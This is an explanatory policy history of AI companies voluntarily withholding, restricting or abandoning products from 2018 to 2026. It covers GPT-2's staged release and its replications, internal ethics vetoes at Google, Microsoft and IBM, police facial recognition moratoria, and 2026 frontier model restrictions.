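# When AI companies hold back: products withheld, restricted or abandoned by choice, 2018 to 2026

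## What counts as voluntary restraint, and how to read the record

AI companies have sometimes chosen to withhold, restrict or abandon products they had built or could have built. The best-known early case is GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI released in stages in 2019. Since 2018, companies have made similar decisions about facial recognition for the police, voice-copying software and military contracts. In 2026 they did so for several frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of their time.

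These decisions bear on the older question of whether anyone can hold back a technology that promises money or power. Matthijs Maas's essay *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022) defines restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing a technology, or at least from deploying it. Maas finds a surprising number of examples, including radiological weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered. AI companies have rarely gone that far. Their decisions have mostly covered one version of a product, one group of customers or a limited period, so describing them requires more specific terms.

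### The forms restraint takes

Six terms cover nearly all the cases:

- *Withholding* means not releasing a product that exists and works. In September 2026 OpenAI chose not to release its new model GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns, as CBS News reported in *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*.
- *Restricted release* means giving a product only to selected users, or only with some functions switched off. Anthropic tightly limited access to its Mythos model over cybersecurity fears, according to AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026).
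- *Staged release* means releasing weaker versions first and stronger ones later, while watching for harm. OpenAI published GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months, as *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts.
- A *moratorium* is a declared stop to selling or offering something, for a set time or until a condition is met. Amazon announced a one-year pause in selling facial recognition to the police in June 2020, two days after the announcement covered in Route Fifty's *IBM bows out of facial recognition market* (2020).
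- *Abandonment* is a decision to stop building or using a system, a definition that comes from Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*. IBM's exit from general-purpose facial recognition is an example.
- A *training pause* is a stop to training or testing a model, as distinct from a stop to releasing it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the trial-and-reward part of training, on the company's latest models.

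A restricted release limits who can use a model, while a staged release limits how capable the released version is. In practice companies mix the two. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) describes a developer that gives a few selected customers access to a model and then adds more. As long as the developer hosts the model itself, it can update or shut down every copy when something goes wrong. It loses that option once it publishes the model's weights, or parameters, for download, because it cannot recall them. In 2022 Stability AI meant to offer its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service for a while before publishing the weights, but according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, the weights leaked after 12 days.

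Some decisions come before a product exists. Chappidi and Singh call a decision not to build a proposed system "non-development". It is the hardest kind to study because often the only evidence is a refused request.

### Degrees of voluntariness

A company acts voluntarily, in the minimal sense, when it could lawfully have done something else. How voluntary its choice was depends on the consequences it would have faced if it had carried on.

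Google's face search engine sits near the free end of the scale, because the decision to withhold it seems to have come from inside the company. In *Why Silicon Valley hasn't released face search engines* (Allyn, 2023), the reporter Kashmir Hill recalled Eric Schmidt of Google saying in 2011 that face search was the one technology Google had developed and decided to hold back, since a dictator, for example, could abuse it. Even so, executives who make such a choice can usually foresee bad publicity. Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, told an internal meeting in 2021 that identifying a stranger at a dinner party by face recognition was "hugely controversial", according to a summary of New York Times reporting by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

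Protest changes where a case falls on the scale. Employees may refuse to work on a project, or campaigners may threaten a company's reputation. Chappidi and Singh count this pressure as a separate cause from the ethical concern behind it, because an organisation may take a concern seriously only after somebody presses it to.

Lawsuits make it expensive for a company to carry on as before. Illinois, for instance, has a law protecting people from some uses of face scans by private companies. A company facing a claim under such a law can still choose to fight, pay or change its product. Expected regulation works similarly, except that the cost lies in the future. When a ban looks likely, a company that leaves the market early gives up only the sales it would have made before the ban. It may also hope to influence the rules. IBM announced its exit from facial recognition in a letter to five members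 of Congress who had just sponsored police reform bills, so its decision involved both protest and expected regulation.

Restraint at a government's request is the least clearly voluntary kind. In June 2026 two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance. OpenAI agreed and called the arrangement voluntary, but objected to it as a long-term default (Roytburg and Nolan, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*, 2026). The administration lifted the limits in July after government testing (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026).

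No order required OpenAI to agree to the request. But less than two weeks before the request became public, the Commerce Department had shown in Anthropic's case what an order could do, and OpenAI wanted a quick path to general release. Jonathan Iwry of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab told Fortune that the government was using existing powers to create "a backdoor licensing regime". The GPT-5.6 decision still counts as voluntary, but only just, and it is poor evidence of what OpenAI would have done if the government had left it alone.

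Restrictions that the law compels do not count as voluntary restraint. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it had to disable both models for every customer to comply, and that it disagreed with the order. However, its earlier decision to limit access to Mythos was voluntary. Because the same product can be restricted both by choice and under compulsion, it makes more sense to classify each decision than each product.

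### Questions to put to every case

The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, run by the research group AI Impacts, looks for cases in which someone could have expected substantial value from a technology but held off because of harm to other people. For each case, it aims to record how much value the actor gave up and what caused the restraint. Many AI cases fail one of the two conditions, either because the actor expected little value or because something other than harm to others caused the restraint. Six questions help to show which condition a case fails.

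Each case raises three questions: what the company held back, what reason it gave, and what triggered the decision. The first matters because a company gives up much less by shelving a research prototype than a finished service with customers. The stated reason is only a starting point for finding the trigger, which is the event or pressure that came just before the decision and best explains it. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote in a June 2020 letter that the company opposed the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance and racial profiling. The letter came two weeks after the police killing of George Floyd, during the protests that followed. A person familiar with the matter told Reuters, in a report carried by The Express Tribune, that IBM had made its product decisions over a period of months. The protests may therefore have affected when and how IBM announced its exit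 more than whether it left.

A company may also hold back for internal reasons. OpenAI attributed its August 2026 slowdown partly to a security incident involving the AI platform Hugging Face and partly to early signs that an upcoming model might reach a capability threshold. This is a level of dangerous ability, defined in advance, at which a company has said it will add safeguards or stop.

The fourth question is how much the company gave up. Companies seldom publish a figure. OpenAI wrote that securing its research systems had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no figure. IBM seems to have given up less, since its facial recognition business brought in no significant revenue, according to a CNBC report that SiliconANGLE (2020) cited.

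The fifth question is what rivals already offered. When one company holds back and another supplier fills the gap, the result is substitution. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) starts from the observation that withholding a model delays only those who have no other route to a comparable capability. In its mathematical model of AI release, restriction gives attackers a relative advantage when they find substitutes faster than defenders do. Casual misuse and irreversible losses can tip the balance the other way, so the paper does not conclude that companies should release everything. For example, Google and Meta kept their face search tools in-house, while two small companies, PimEyes and Clearview AI, respectively opened a face search website and supplied law enforcement. The large companies' restraint kept face search away from their own vast audiences, but it was still available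 elsewhere.

The last question is how the case ended, and especially whether there was a reversal, meaning that the company later released, sold or resumed what it had held back. Companies do not always announce reversals. Chappidi and Singh discarded many apparent abandonments from their sample because the system had returned elsewhere, later or with one feature changed. HireVue, for instance, removed facial analysis from its job-screening software but kept the software.

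### Quiet vetoes and public announcements

Most decisions not to build or sell something leave no public trace. Abandoned projects get fewer resources and less documentation than active ones, and the people who worked on them have less reason to talk about them. In September 2021, Reuters reported some exceptions in *Voice mimicry and mind control*, which covered products that Google, Microsoft and IBM had stopped or limited internally.

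The most expensive of these vetoes was probably at Google's cloud division. In September 2020 a financial firm asked it for an AI system to help decide whom to lend money to. The division expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year and wanted a foothold in it. In October an ethics committee of about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers, known internally as Lemonaid, voted unanimously against the proposal. The members reasoned that the system would have to learn from past lending and so risked repeating past discrimination. Lemonaid had turned down three similar proposals in the previous year, as Reuters reported, and both Tracy Pizzo Frey, the cloud division's managing director for Responsible AI, and her counterpart in sales wanted a general rule. The committee then barred all deals on creditworthiness until research on unfair bias had advanced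 enough. In the terms used above, this decision turned a case of non-development into a conditional moratorium.

Google also held back software that reads emotions from faces. In 2020 a company-wide council of more than a dozen top executives and engineers ruled against new services of this kind, partly because people in different cultures connect facial cues with different feelings. A second cloud committee, Iced Tea, then reviewed a service that Google had sold since 2015, which sorted photographs into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise. The committee blocked 13 more emotions that the product team had planned to add, including embarrassment and contentment.

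Microsoft restricted the release of software that could reproduce a person's voice from a short sample. Its Sensitive Uses panel, a group of specialists in fields such as human rights and engineering, debated the release for more than two years and consulted the company's president, Brad Smith. The panel weighed the benefit to people with impaired speech against the risk of political deepfakes. It approved full release in February 2021, on condition that Microsoft verify the consent of anyone whose voice a customer wanted to copy and that trained staff approve each purchase.

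Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, a client asked IBM for facial recognition adapted to spot fevers and face coverings. A board of about 20 IBM department leaders declined the request. It judged that manual checks would work and be less intrusive, since nobody would keep photographs in a database.

All these decisions were close to the free end of the scale, but not at it. The three companies had set up their committees in 2017 and 2018 as public and political scrutiny of AI failures grew, and by 2021 the European Union was drafting its AI Act. Reuters learned of the vetoes from the companies' own ethics chiefs, several of whom sat on the panels, so these are quiet vetoes that the companies were willing to make public. The interviews were unlikely to cover proposals that a committee approved despite objections. Rights activists told Reuters that such committees cannot be truly independent, and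 that competitive pressure limits how open they can be.

Loudly announced restraint has a different weakness, because it can also serve as advertising. When Anthropic declared Mythos too dangerous for general release in 2026, *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, acknowledged that the caution might be justified but saw "elements of a publicity stunt" in it and drew a parallel with GPT-2. The AI critic Gary Marcus went further in *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, pointing out that Anthropic's valuation jumped after the announcement and that two months later the company added some guardrails and put the model on sale.

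The events did happen in that order. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reported the launch on 9 June. But the order fits equally well with an innocent explanation, that the guardrails took two months to build. The public also received Fable, a limited version, while access to the full Mythos remained restricted. An announcement alone is weak evidence of sacrifice because it has publicity value, though that value does not show that the danger is invented.

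Commercial failure can also be mistaken for caution, because in both cases a product disappears. Early in 2026 OpenAI dropped its video generator Sora as it cut side projects that used a lot of server capacity, while Google and xAI continued with theirs. The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* makes the commercial motive clear, but a reader who saw only a list of discontinued AI products might well count Sora as restraint. The reasons given for abandoning AI systems also vary by source. Chappidi and Singh found that ethical concerns dominated among abandoned systems in a public database of AI incidents, whereas practitioners who answered their survey mostly blamed technical trouble, money and internal priorities.

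Maas warns of the opposite mistake, undercounting restraint. When someone gives up a technology out of real concern, observers tend to decide afterwards that it would never have worked anyway. Both errors are easiest to avoid when evidence from before the decision shows what the company wanted. Google's lending veto meets this standard fairly well, since the sales side had a customer and the division saw a large market. IBM had little revenue to lose when it left facial recognition, so its exit does not meet the standard.

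## GPT-2: the staged release of 2019

On 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. Given a few lines on a familiar subject, the model could write a coherent continuation of a page or more, although it often needed several tries. AI researchers normally published a paper, the code and the trained model together, so that others could check the work and build on it. OpenAI published a paper but withheld the data, the training code and the full model of 1.5 billion parameters. It released a model about a twelfth of that size instead.

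In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI listed four misuses it feared: misleading news articles, impersonation of people online, automated abuse or fakery on social media, and automated spam and phishing. The company called its decision an experiment, admitted that it was not sure the decision was right, and promised to discuss the matter again in six months. It conceded that some researchers could reproduce the model, and hoped only to limit who would do so at first and to give the field time to talk. The announcement never called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. That description came from the press, which used it throughout the year, up to The Next Web's *Remember that scary AI text-generator that was too dangerous to release?* (2019).

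In February OpenAI had not promised to release the larger versions at all. Only in May did it describe its policy as staged release. The releases ran as follows:

| Date (2019) | Parameters | Published alongside |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Research paper, code for generating text |
| May | 355 million | Samples of text from all four models, a simple detector |
| 20 August | 774 million | Report on the first six months, template agreement for sharing models |
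| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Updated report, a stronger detector |

Accounts from early 2019 give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million, which were OpenAI's original figures.

### How OpenAI reached the decision

Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, gives the fullest account, drawing on 42 interviews with members of the AI research community. A senior member of OpenAI, whom Shevlane calls Cameron, recalled that staff spent 2018 playing with the model and asking other people whether "deep fakes for text" were something to worry about. Some told him not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. Around the turn of the year, Cameron generated fake news about Theresa May and Brexit while sitting in an airport. He shared samples with colleagues, taking care not to pick only the best, and they grew more alarmed.

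Cameron told Shevlane that OpenAI withheld GPT-2 partly because of possible misuse and partly as a symbol, to show that a laboratory could depart from the default of publishing. GPT-2 gave the company a chance to act on earlier ideas about limiting publication. Some of its staff had helped write a 2018 report on the malicious use of AI, which discussed whether researchers should sometimes delay publication for security reasons. In its charter, published the same year, OpenAI predicted that safety concerns would reduce what it published.

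Google's work on Transformer-XL, a related design, then affected the timing. In January 2019 its researchers listed generating realistic long articles among the design's exciting applications. Cameron and his colleagues expected Google to publish without any such caution, so OpenAI had to speak first if it wanted to set the terms of the discussion.

No law, customer or protest forced the decision, so it sits near the voluntary end of the scale. It also cost little money, because GPT-2 was a research result that OpenAI did not yet sell. The company did risk its standing among researchers, and Cameron said OpenAI had expected a bad reception.

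### What nine months of testing found

OpenAI gave four outside institutions early access to the larger models. Its template agreement required partners to submit manuscripts to OpenAI 30 days before sending them to a publisher, and allowed the company to block publication only on safety grounds. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) collected the results.

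Sarah Kreps of Cornell University and Miles McCain tested whether readers believed GPT-2's news stories. In their early work, they had the models continue a real New York Times article and kept the three or four most readable of every 20 attempts. Readers judged stories from the 355-million-parameter model credible about 66% of the time. The two larger models scored around 75%, statistically similar to real Times articles. In August OpenAI cited one group of readers in which 72% found the synthetic articles credible, compared with 83% for genuine ones, and wrote that such findings made it more cautious about releasing models.

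A follow-up in October left out the human selection, which made it a better test of mass-produced disinformation. Each of the three larger models wrote 300 stories from the first sentence of an article about the seizure of a North Korean cargo ship, and software removed stray advertisements. Two hundred people per model each read one story and rated it from 1 to 4 for believability, accuracy and clarity. Kreps and McCain added up each reader's ratings and rescaled the totals from 1 to 10. The averages were 6.07 for the 355-million-parameter model, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter model and 6.91 for the full model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, although the full model produced more stories with top marks.

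Many readers excused errors because a story seemed plausible, but one objected that the text described two long nuclear wars between the United States and North Korea. No reader wrote that a machine might be the author. Kreps and McCain reported no score for a genuine article on this scale, so the averages compare the models only with one another.

OpenAI cited the small gain from 774 million to 1.5 billion parameters as a reason for releasing the full model. But the larger jump had come one step earlier, and OpenAI had released the 774-million-parameter model about two months before the follow-up measured that jump. Comparing each model only with the previous release can also miss a large change that builds up over several small steps.

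A detector built on a separate language model called RoBERTa identified text from the full GPT-2 with about 95% accuracy, but a simpler one was less reliable. OpenAI's simple detector, which counted words and pairs of words, was 88% accurate on text from the smallest model and 74% accurate on text from the largest, where guessing would score 50%. Its accuracy rose to between 93% and 97% when the models chose each word from only their 40 most likely candidates, which makes their prose more predictable.

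That is too low for a website to rely on. If one post in 100 is machine-written and the detector misclassifies 5% of both human and machine posts, then out of 10,000 posts it would correctly flag 95 machine-written ones and wrongly flag 495 written by people. OpenAI estimated that a working system would need at least 99.9% accuracy, and recommended combining detectors with human judgment and with data about accounts and posting patterns.

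The Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism studied what a determined group could do with GPT-2 by training it further on four collections of extremist writing: white supremacist, Marxist-Leninist, jihadist and anarchist. The resulting models quickly learned the vocabulary of their sources and mostly kept to the intended ideology, though one switched to anti-imperialism partway through a far-right tract. In a small sample, the extra training also made the text much harder for an existing detector to recognise as machine-written. But the detector almost never mistook human writing for machine writing, so even a few flagged texts from one network would justify suspicion.

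OpenAI found little misuse. It watched forums with a history of spreading disinformation and organising hate campaigns, and saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code or working operation. The people discussing it showed limited technical understanding, and their interest had faded by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought that press coverage of the announcement had prompted much of the talk. They acknowledged that their method could miss states and sophisticated criminals. Also, the public could not download the full model from OpenAI for most of the period, so the lack of visible misuse is evidence mainly about the smaller versions.

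### The copies

Staged release could work only while nobody else published an equivalent model. By August more than five groups had told OpenAI they had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a version more than five times as large.

Grover was the first of the well-known models similar to GPT-2. A team from the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, began the project in April 2019 and published it in late May. They trained Grover specifically to write fake news, and trained a detector to catch it. Readers rated Grover's propaganda as more trustworthy than propaganda written by people. The team did not put the largest version online at first, but the lead researcher, Rowan Zellers, sent it to researchers who emailed him, after looking them up on Google. The team also published its training code, which OpenAI had not done. In September it released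 the largest version too, because similar models were available by then.

In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had reproduced the full GPT-2. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, Leahy (2019) estimated that he had spent about 200 hours and €600 to €800 of his own money. A Google research programme gave him free computing power, which was the expensive part. He planned to publish the model on 1 July unless somebody gave him a convincing reason not to.

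Leahy then had two conversations, which Shevlane reconstructed from interviews. In the first, Jack Clark, the head of OpenAI's policy team, explained the possible misuses in more detail than the announcement had. Leahy took his points seriously but still leaned towards publishing. In the second, a researcher named Buck at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the safety of future superintelligent systems, argued that GPT-2 itself would do little harm, but that AI researchers needed to learn to respect a colleague's request for time before somebody built something truly dangerous. Leahy changed his mind at once, because he did not want to become the famous first person to break the norm.

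Leahy turned out to have given up little by withholding his model. With OpenAI's help he measured it properly and reported the results in *Addendum*. On a test of predicting words in Wikipedia articles, it scored 43.79, against 18.67 for the original (lower is better). He judged it no more dangerous than the smallest GPT-2, which anyone could already download. He still held it back, partly because somebody might use it as a shortcut to a better model and partly because publishing it would have weakened his argument.

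On 22 August, two days after OpenAI's third release, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, published a 1.5-billion-parameter copy of GPT-2. Google again supplied the computing, worth about $50,000 according to *OpenGPT-2*, the paper they wrote with colleagues. The students had not worked with language models before and adapted much of their code from Grover. They argued that OpenAI's delay depended on GPT-2 being hard to copy, that it was not, and that defenders needed such models to recognise synthetic text. Shevlane read their test results as showing that the copy was slightly worse than the full GPT-2 and better than the version OpenAI had just released.

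The students had sent GPT-2's creators technical questions and received no reply, but they had not approached OpenAI's policy staff. A call like Clark's with Leahy might have dissuaded them from publishing, though their reasons for doing so were firmer than Leahy's. They also built a dataset like the one OpenAI had withheld. According to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023), people were still downloading their version nearly 500,000 times a month.

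In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a model with 1.6 billion parameters that let users choose the style of the text, including the style of a conspiracy forum. Critics had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful to propagandists, and CTRL removed much of that difficulty. Its creators asked users to avoid a list of harms but acknowledged that the request had no legal force. They also argued that voluntary moratoriums by scientists could not adequately control misuse.

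Shevlane estimates that the policy delayed a malicious user's access to a comparable model by about four to seven months, and calls it a partial success. When OpenAI released the full model in November, it acknowledged that others had published larger models since August. It said it was completing its original plan so that the field would have a full example to study. Cameron admitted that the spread of similar models had contributed to the decision. By then, people could use those models instead, so the restriction had almost no effect and lifting it gave up little protection, whatever the credibility tests had found.

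### Publicity, openness and the attempt to set a norm

Many researchers disliked the policy from the start. Some thought GPT-2 was too ordinary to deserve special treatment, and if so, the warnings looked like a way to claim a breakthrough. One joked on Twitter that a small improvement on a standard test had apparently made a model dangerous, and another wrote that the work was squarely in the mainstream of the field.

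Shevlane explains why a laboratory can hardly avoid this suspicion. A powerful new ability brings both scientific credit and risk, so a company that warns about the risk also seems to be claiming the credit. University researchers already resented industry laboratories for marketing their papers better. The interviews are evidence against a purely promotional motive, since the worry inside OpenAI began months before the announcement. However, the people who described that worry had an interest in how it looked. They also said openly that they wanted attention for the question of what to publish.

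The complaint about open research was more practical. Zellers told Shevlane that withholding the model was the biggest danger, because researchers would then have no defence when an adversary built one. OpenAI had partly answered this in May by publishing about 250,000 samples from each model at each of its main settings, which was enough to train a detector. But the Middlebury results showed that further training could disguise a model's output. Outsiders needed the model itself to study that, and four partner institutions were a poor substitute for a whole field. Opinion was still less uniform than the mockery suggested. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published by the teaching group fast.ai the day after the announcement, made a case for release but did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have released the model.

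The best defence of the policy was that researchers needed to start changing their habits early, whether or not GPT-2 was dangerous. Cameron expected progress to continue and thought that researchers had to start while doing so still seemed "like a big joke", or they would not be ready when it mattered. By that standard the record is mixed. Hugging Face, a company that builds language software, kept its largest conversational model private, and the start-up AI21 Labs released only a model of a size already in circulation. Zellers held back his largest model for months even though he disagreed with OpenAI about the risk. Salesforce and the Brown students did not withhold theirs. Shevlane doubts that a field organised like AI research could have done much better, because it has hundreds of separate institutions, universities have little power to stop their staff from publishing, and careers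 depend on papers.

Clark, who had defended the policy in 2019 and later moved to Anthropic, reassessed it in *Import AI 375* (Clark, 2024). He concluded that OpenAI had predicted the misuses correctly but misjudged when they would happen. All four had happened, but mostly with much better systems and with less effect than he had feared. The most disruptive use was one that OpenAI had not listed, mass-producing low-grade text to make money. He and his colleagues had imagined the abuser as an evil version of OpenAI, but abuse spread once simple interfaces let people with few skills use the technology. He also thought that they had run too few experiments to support their claims.

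Clark suspects that the slow release backfired by provoking people to build copies and prove OpenAI wrong. Leahy's case supports this, since he told Shevlane that the air of mystery around GPT-2 made copying it more attractive. But the number of copies is a poor measure of failure, because fewer people would have replicated the full model if OpenAI had published it in February and everyone already had it. The backlash did more damage to OpenAI's attempt to set a norm, because that attempt needed the goodwill of the people the slow release annoyed.

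Clark also argued that nobody can control a technology whose price falls as fast as GPT-2's did. He put the cost of training it at about $50,000 in 2019 and estimated that the same job cost about $250 in 2024, thanks to cheaper computing and better methods. This is a strong objection to withholding a model permanently, but it is much weaker against a delay of a few months, which is all that staged release offered, provided that somebody uses the time to prepare. Clark had become wary of strict regulation based on confident forecasts, but he still supported one proposal from the 2019 announcement, that governments should track what AI systems can do.

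### From published weights to paid access

In 2020 OpenAI kept the weights of its next model, GPT-3, instead of releasing them in stages. It charged customers to use the model through an application programming interface (API), which let their software send text to the model on OpenAI's servers and receive a reply. GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters, more than a hundred times as many as GPT-2, so two students with donated computing could no longer expect to reproduce OpenAI's latest model over a summer.

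With the API, OpenAI no longer had to choose between publishing a model's weights and leaving most people without the model, a choice that had made GPT-2 awkward to release. It could admit customers gradually and keep control of the model by hosting it. Shevlane studied three arrangements and considers this one the most radical departure from academic publishing, and the one that made the laboratory most responsible for the effects of its technology.

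By keeping GPT-3's weights private, OpenAI also turned restriction into a business model, which Anthropic still relied on when it limited access to Mythos in 2026. Withholding GPT-2's weights had earned OpenAI nothing, but withholding GPT-3's protected the company's sales as well as the public. After 2020, not publishing weights was therefore much weaker evidence that a company was making a sacrifice. Zellers's objection also became harder to answer, because OpenAI had scheduled no final release that would give outside researchers the model itself.

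## Facial recognition: police sales moratoria and Meta's shutdown

Facial recognition software converts a photograph of a face into a string of numbers, called a template or faceprint. It can compare two templates to check that a traveller matches a passport, or search a database for a match to one template to identify someone. Police mostly want the software for searches. Related software, called facial analysis, estimates traits such as gender, age or mood without identifying the person.

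By 2020 Amazon and Microsoft sold both kinds as hosted services, so they could cut off a whole group of customers in a day, but police forces already had other suppliers.

### Three decisions in four days

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft announced their decisions between 8 and 11 June 2020. The terms differed a good deal, though newspapers tended to report them as one movement.

| | IBM | Amazon | Microsoft |
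|---|---|---|---|
| What stopped | Offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software | Police use of Amazon's facial recognition | Sales of facial recognition to police departments |
| Who was cut off | All new customers | Police | US police departments |
| Until when | No end date | One year | Until a national law grounded in human rights |
| Left open | Support for existing clients; systems built for one client | Groups looking for missing children and trafficking victims | Federal agencies, foreign police, all other customers |

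IBM's promise sounded the broadest, but its wording allowed the most exceptions. In its letter to Congress, IBM (2020) wrote that it "no longer offers general purpose IBM facial recognition or analysis software". General-purpose software is a product that any customer can buy and put to its own use, so the letter did not rule out building a system for a particular client. IBM opposed uses like mass surveillance and racial profiling, but not police technology in general. It called AI a powerful tool for keeping citizens safe and asked for national policies to encourage body cameras and modern data analysis. IBM continued to support existing clients, according to ASIS's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*, which cited Axios.

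Computer Weekly noted that Amazon's announcement was a two-paragraph blog post. It covered police use of facial recognition in Rekognition, Amazon's image-analysis service, but did not define "police" or mention federal agencies. Amazon hoped a year would give Congress time to write rules. DW's *Amazon bans police use of facial recognition tech* (2020) reported that organisations searching for missing or sexually exploited children kept their access. One of the groups Amazon named, Marinus Analytics, makes software for detectives who investigate trafficking, so some police work with Rekognition could continue indirectly.

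A day later, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, promised at an online event that the company would not sell facial recognition to police departments in the United States. The Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won’t sell facial recognition software to police* (2020) reported that it had no such customers at the time. Smith had said in 2019 that Microsoft had turned down a Californian force that wanted facial recognition in its cars and body cameras. The 2020 promise did not cover federal agencies. Within a week of it, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) published emails showing that Microsoft had earlier tried to sell the technology to the Drug Enforcement Administration.

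IBM, Microsoft and Amazon gave up little revenue. IBM's facial recognition business was small, Microsoft had no police sales to lose, and Amazon's police customers paid very little. The Washington Post reported in 2019 that the sheriff's office in Washington County, Oregon, had spent about $700 to upload its photographs and then about $7 a month on searches. Amazon probably gave up more in future influence than in revenue, since a police force that stores its photographs with a cloud company may later buy other services from it.

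All three companies also asked for federal legislation, so their restraint was partly lobbying. Smith had been pressing for rules for two years. A Washington state bill that borrowed heavily from his proposals had failed twice, although the state passed a narrower law on government use of facial recognition in March 2020. Activists wanted outright bans. *Microsoft follows IBM and Amazon in barring police* (Vanian, 2020) reports that Matt Cagle of the ACLU called on Microsoft to stop promoting state bills that he thought would legitimise and expand police use. A company that promises to stay out of a market until a law exists, while helping to draft that law, has some say over when its promise ends. Smith argued that companies could not solve the problem alone, and warned that if every responsible company left, they would cede the market to those "not prepared to make a stand".

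### The audits, the campaign and the protests

The best-known evidence against the software was *Gender Shades*, a 2018 audit by Joy Buolamwini of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Timnit Gebru of Microsoft. They collected 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries and labelled each by skin type and gender. They then ran the photographs through commercial gender classifiers from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii. IBM's system misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women and 0.3% of lighter-skinned men. Microsoft's error rates for the same groups were 20.8% and zero, and Megvii's were 34.5% and 0.8%.

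Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in a follow-up, *Actionable Auditing*, published in January 2019. The three companies had released new versions by then. For darker-skinned women, Microsoft's error rate had dropped to 1.5%, Megvii's to 4.1% and IBM's to 17%. The follow-up added Amazon's Rekognition, which misclassified 31.4% of darker-skinned women and none of the lighter-skinned men.

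Amazon objected that the audit tested facial analysis, whereas police used facial recognition. The objection is partly right. Consumer Reports missed the distinction when it covered IBM's exit, describing the audit as a test of identifying people and writing that a federal study had confirmed the findings. That study, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology in December 2019, tested how well algorithms matched faces to identities. It found that many algorithms wrongly matched two different people 10 to 100 times more often when the faces were African American or Asian than when they were white. Both studies found unequal errors, but the federal one bears more directly on police work, and Amazon had not submitted Rekognition to it.

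The ACLU had tested Rekognition in July 2018 by searching a database of 25,000 arrest photographs for every member of Congress. The software falsely matched 28 of them. People of colour made up about a fifth of Congress but nearly two-fifths of the false matches. Amazon replied that the ACLU had used the default setting, which reports a match at 80% confidence, when police should require 99%. But the Oregon sheriff's office told reporters in 2019 that it did not use a confidence threshold.

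If errors were the only reason for a moratorium, better software would justify selling to police again. Microsoft cut its worst error rate by more than 90% in about a year, although Vanian noted in 2020 that its technology still worked better on white men. Many civil-rights groups had a different objection, that police could use the technology to track protesters and immigrants. That danger grows as the software improves. IBM drew on both arguments in its letter, condemning mass surveillance and asking for audited tests of bias.

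The campaign against Amazon's sales of facial recognition to police began in earnest in May 2018, when the ACLU published documents about sales in Oregon and Orlando, Florida. In June 2018 Amazon employees wrote to Jeff Bezos, then the chief executive, asking him to stop selling the technology to law enforcement. Shareholders also raised the matter at annual meetings. On 27 May 2020 they voted on several proposals about Rekognition and surveillance, none of which passed, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*. Amazon imposed its moratorium two weeks later. Reuters' *Amazon Suspends Police Use of Its Facial Recognition Software for One Year* described it as a reversal of the company's long defence of police use.

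A Minneapolis police officer had murdered George Floyd on 25 May, two days before the vote, and protests spread across the country over the next two weeks. Amazon had kept selling despite the audits, the employees' letter and the shareholder proposals, so the protests best explain the timing. They made police technology a national issue and made legislation more likely. Amazon wrote in its post that Congress appeared ready to act. But the protests alone would not have singled out facial recognition, which earlier research and campaigning had already identified as a specific product for companies to drop.

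*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of 40 campaigns against harmful algorithms, describes a similar build-up. Critics discover a system, gather and spread evidence, and argue with its owner before any decision, and they may repeat these phases. In 24 of the 40 cases an owner eventually abandoned the system, but the researchers counted a system as abandoned if its owner or users dropped it in at least one setting, so even Amazon's pause could count as a success. They also suspected that public records omit some motives, such as financial projections and pressure from shareholders.

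### How the promises held up

In May 2021, shortly before its one-year moratorium was due to end, Amazon extended it until further notice. Congress had not passed the rules that Amazon said it was waiting for. The extension set no end date, so Amazon could lift the moratorium whenever it liked.

The scope of the pause then came into dispute. In January 2024 the news site FedScoop reported that the Justice Department's inventory of AI systems included an early-stage FBI project using Rekognition. The inventory described a plan to adapt the service to find nudity, weapons, explosives and other identifying information in images and video that the FBI had lawfully obtained. Amazon denied that it had relaxed the moratorium. It said the ban covered police use of Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and that the service had many other uses.

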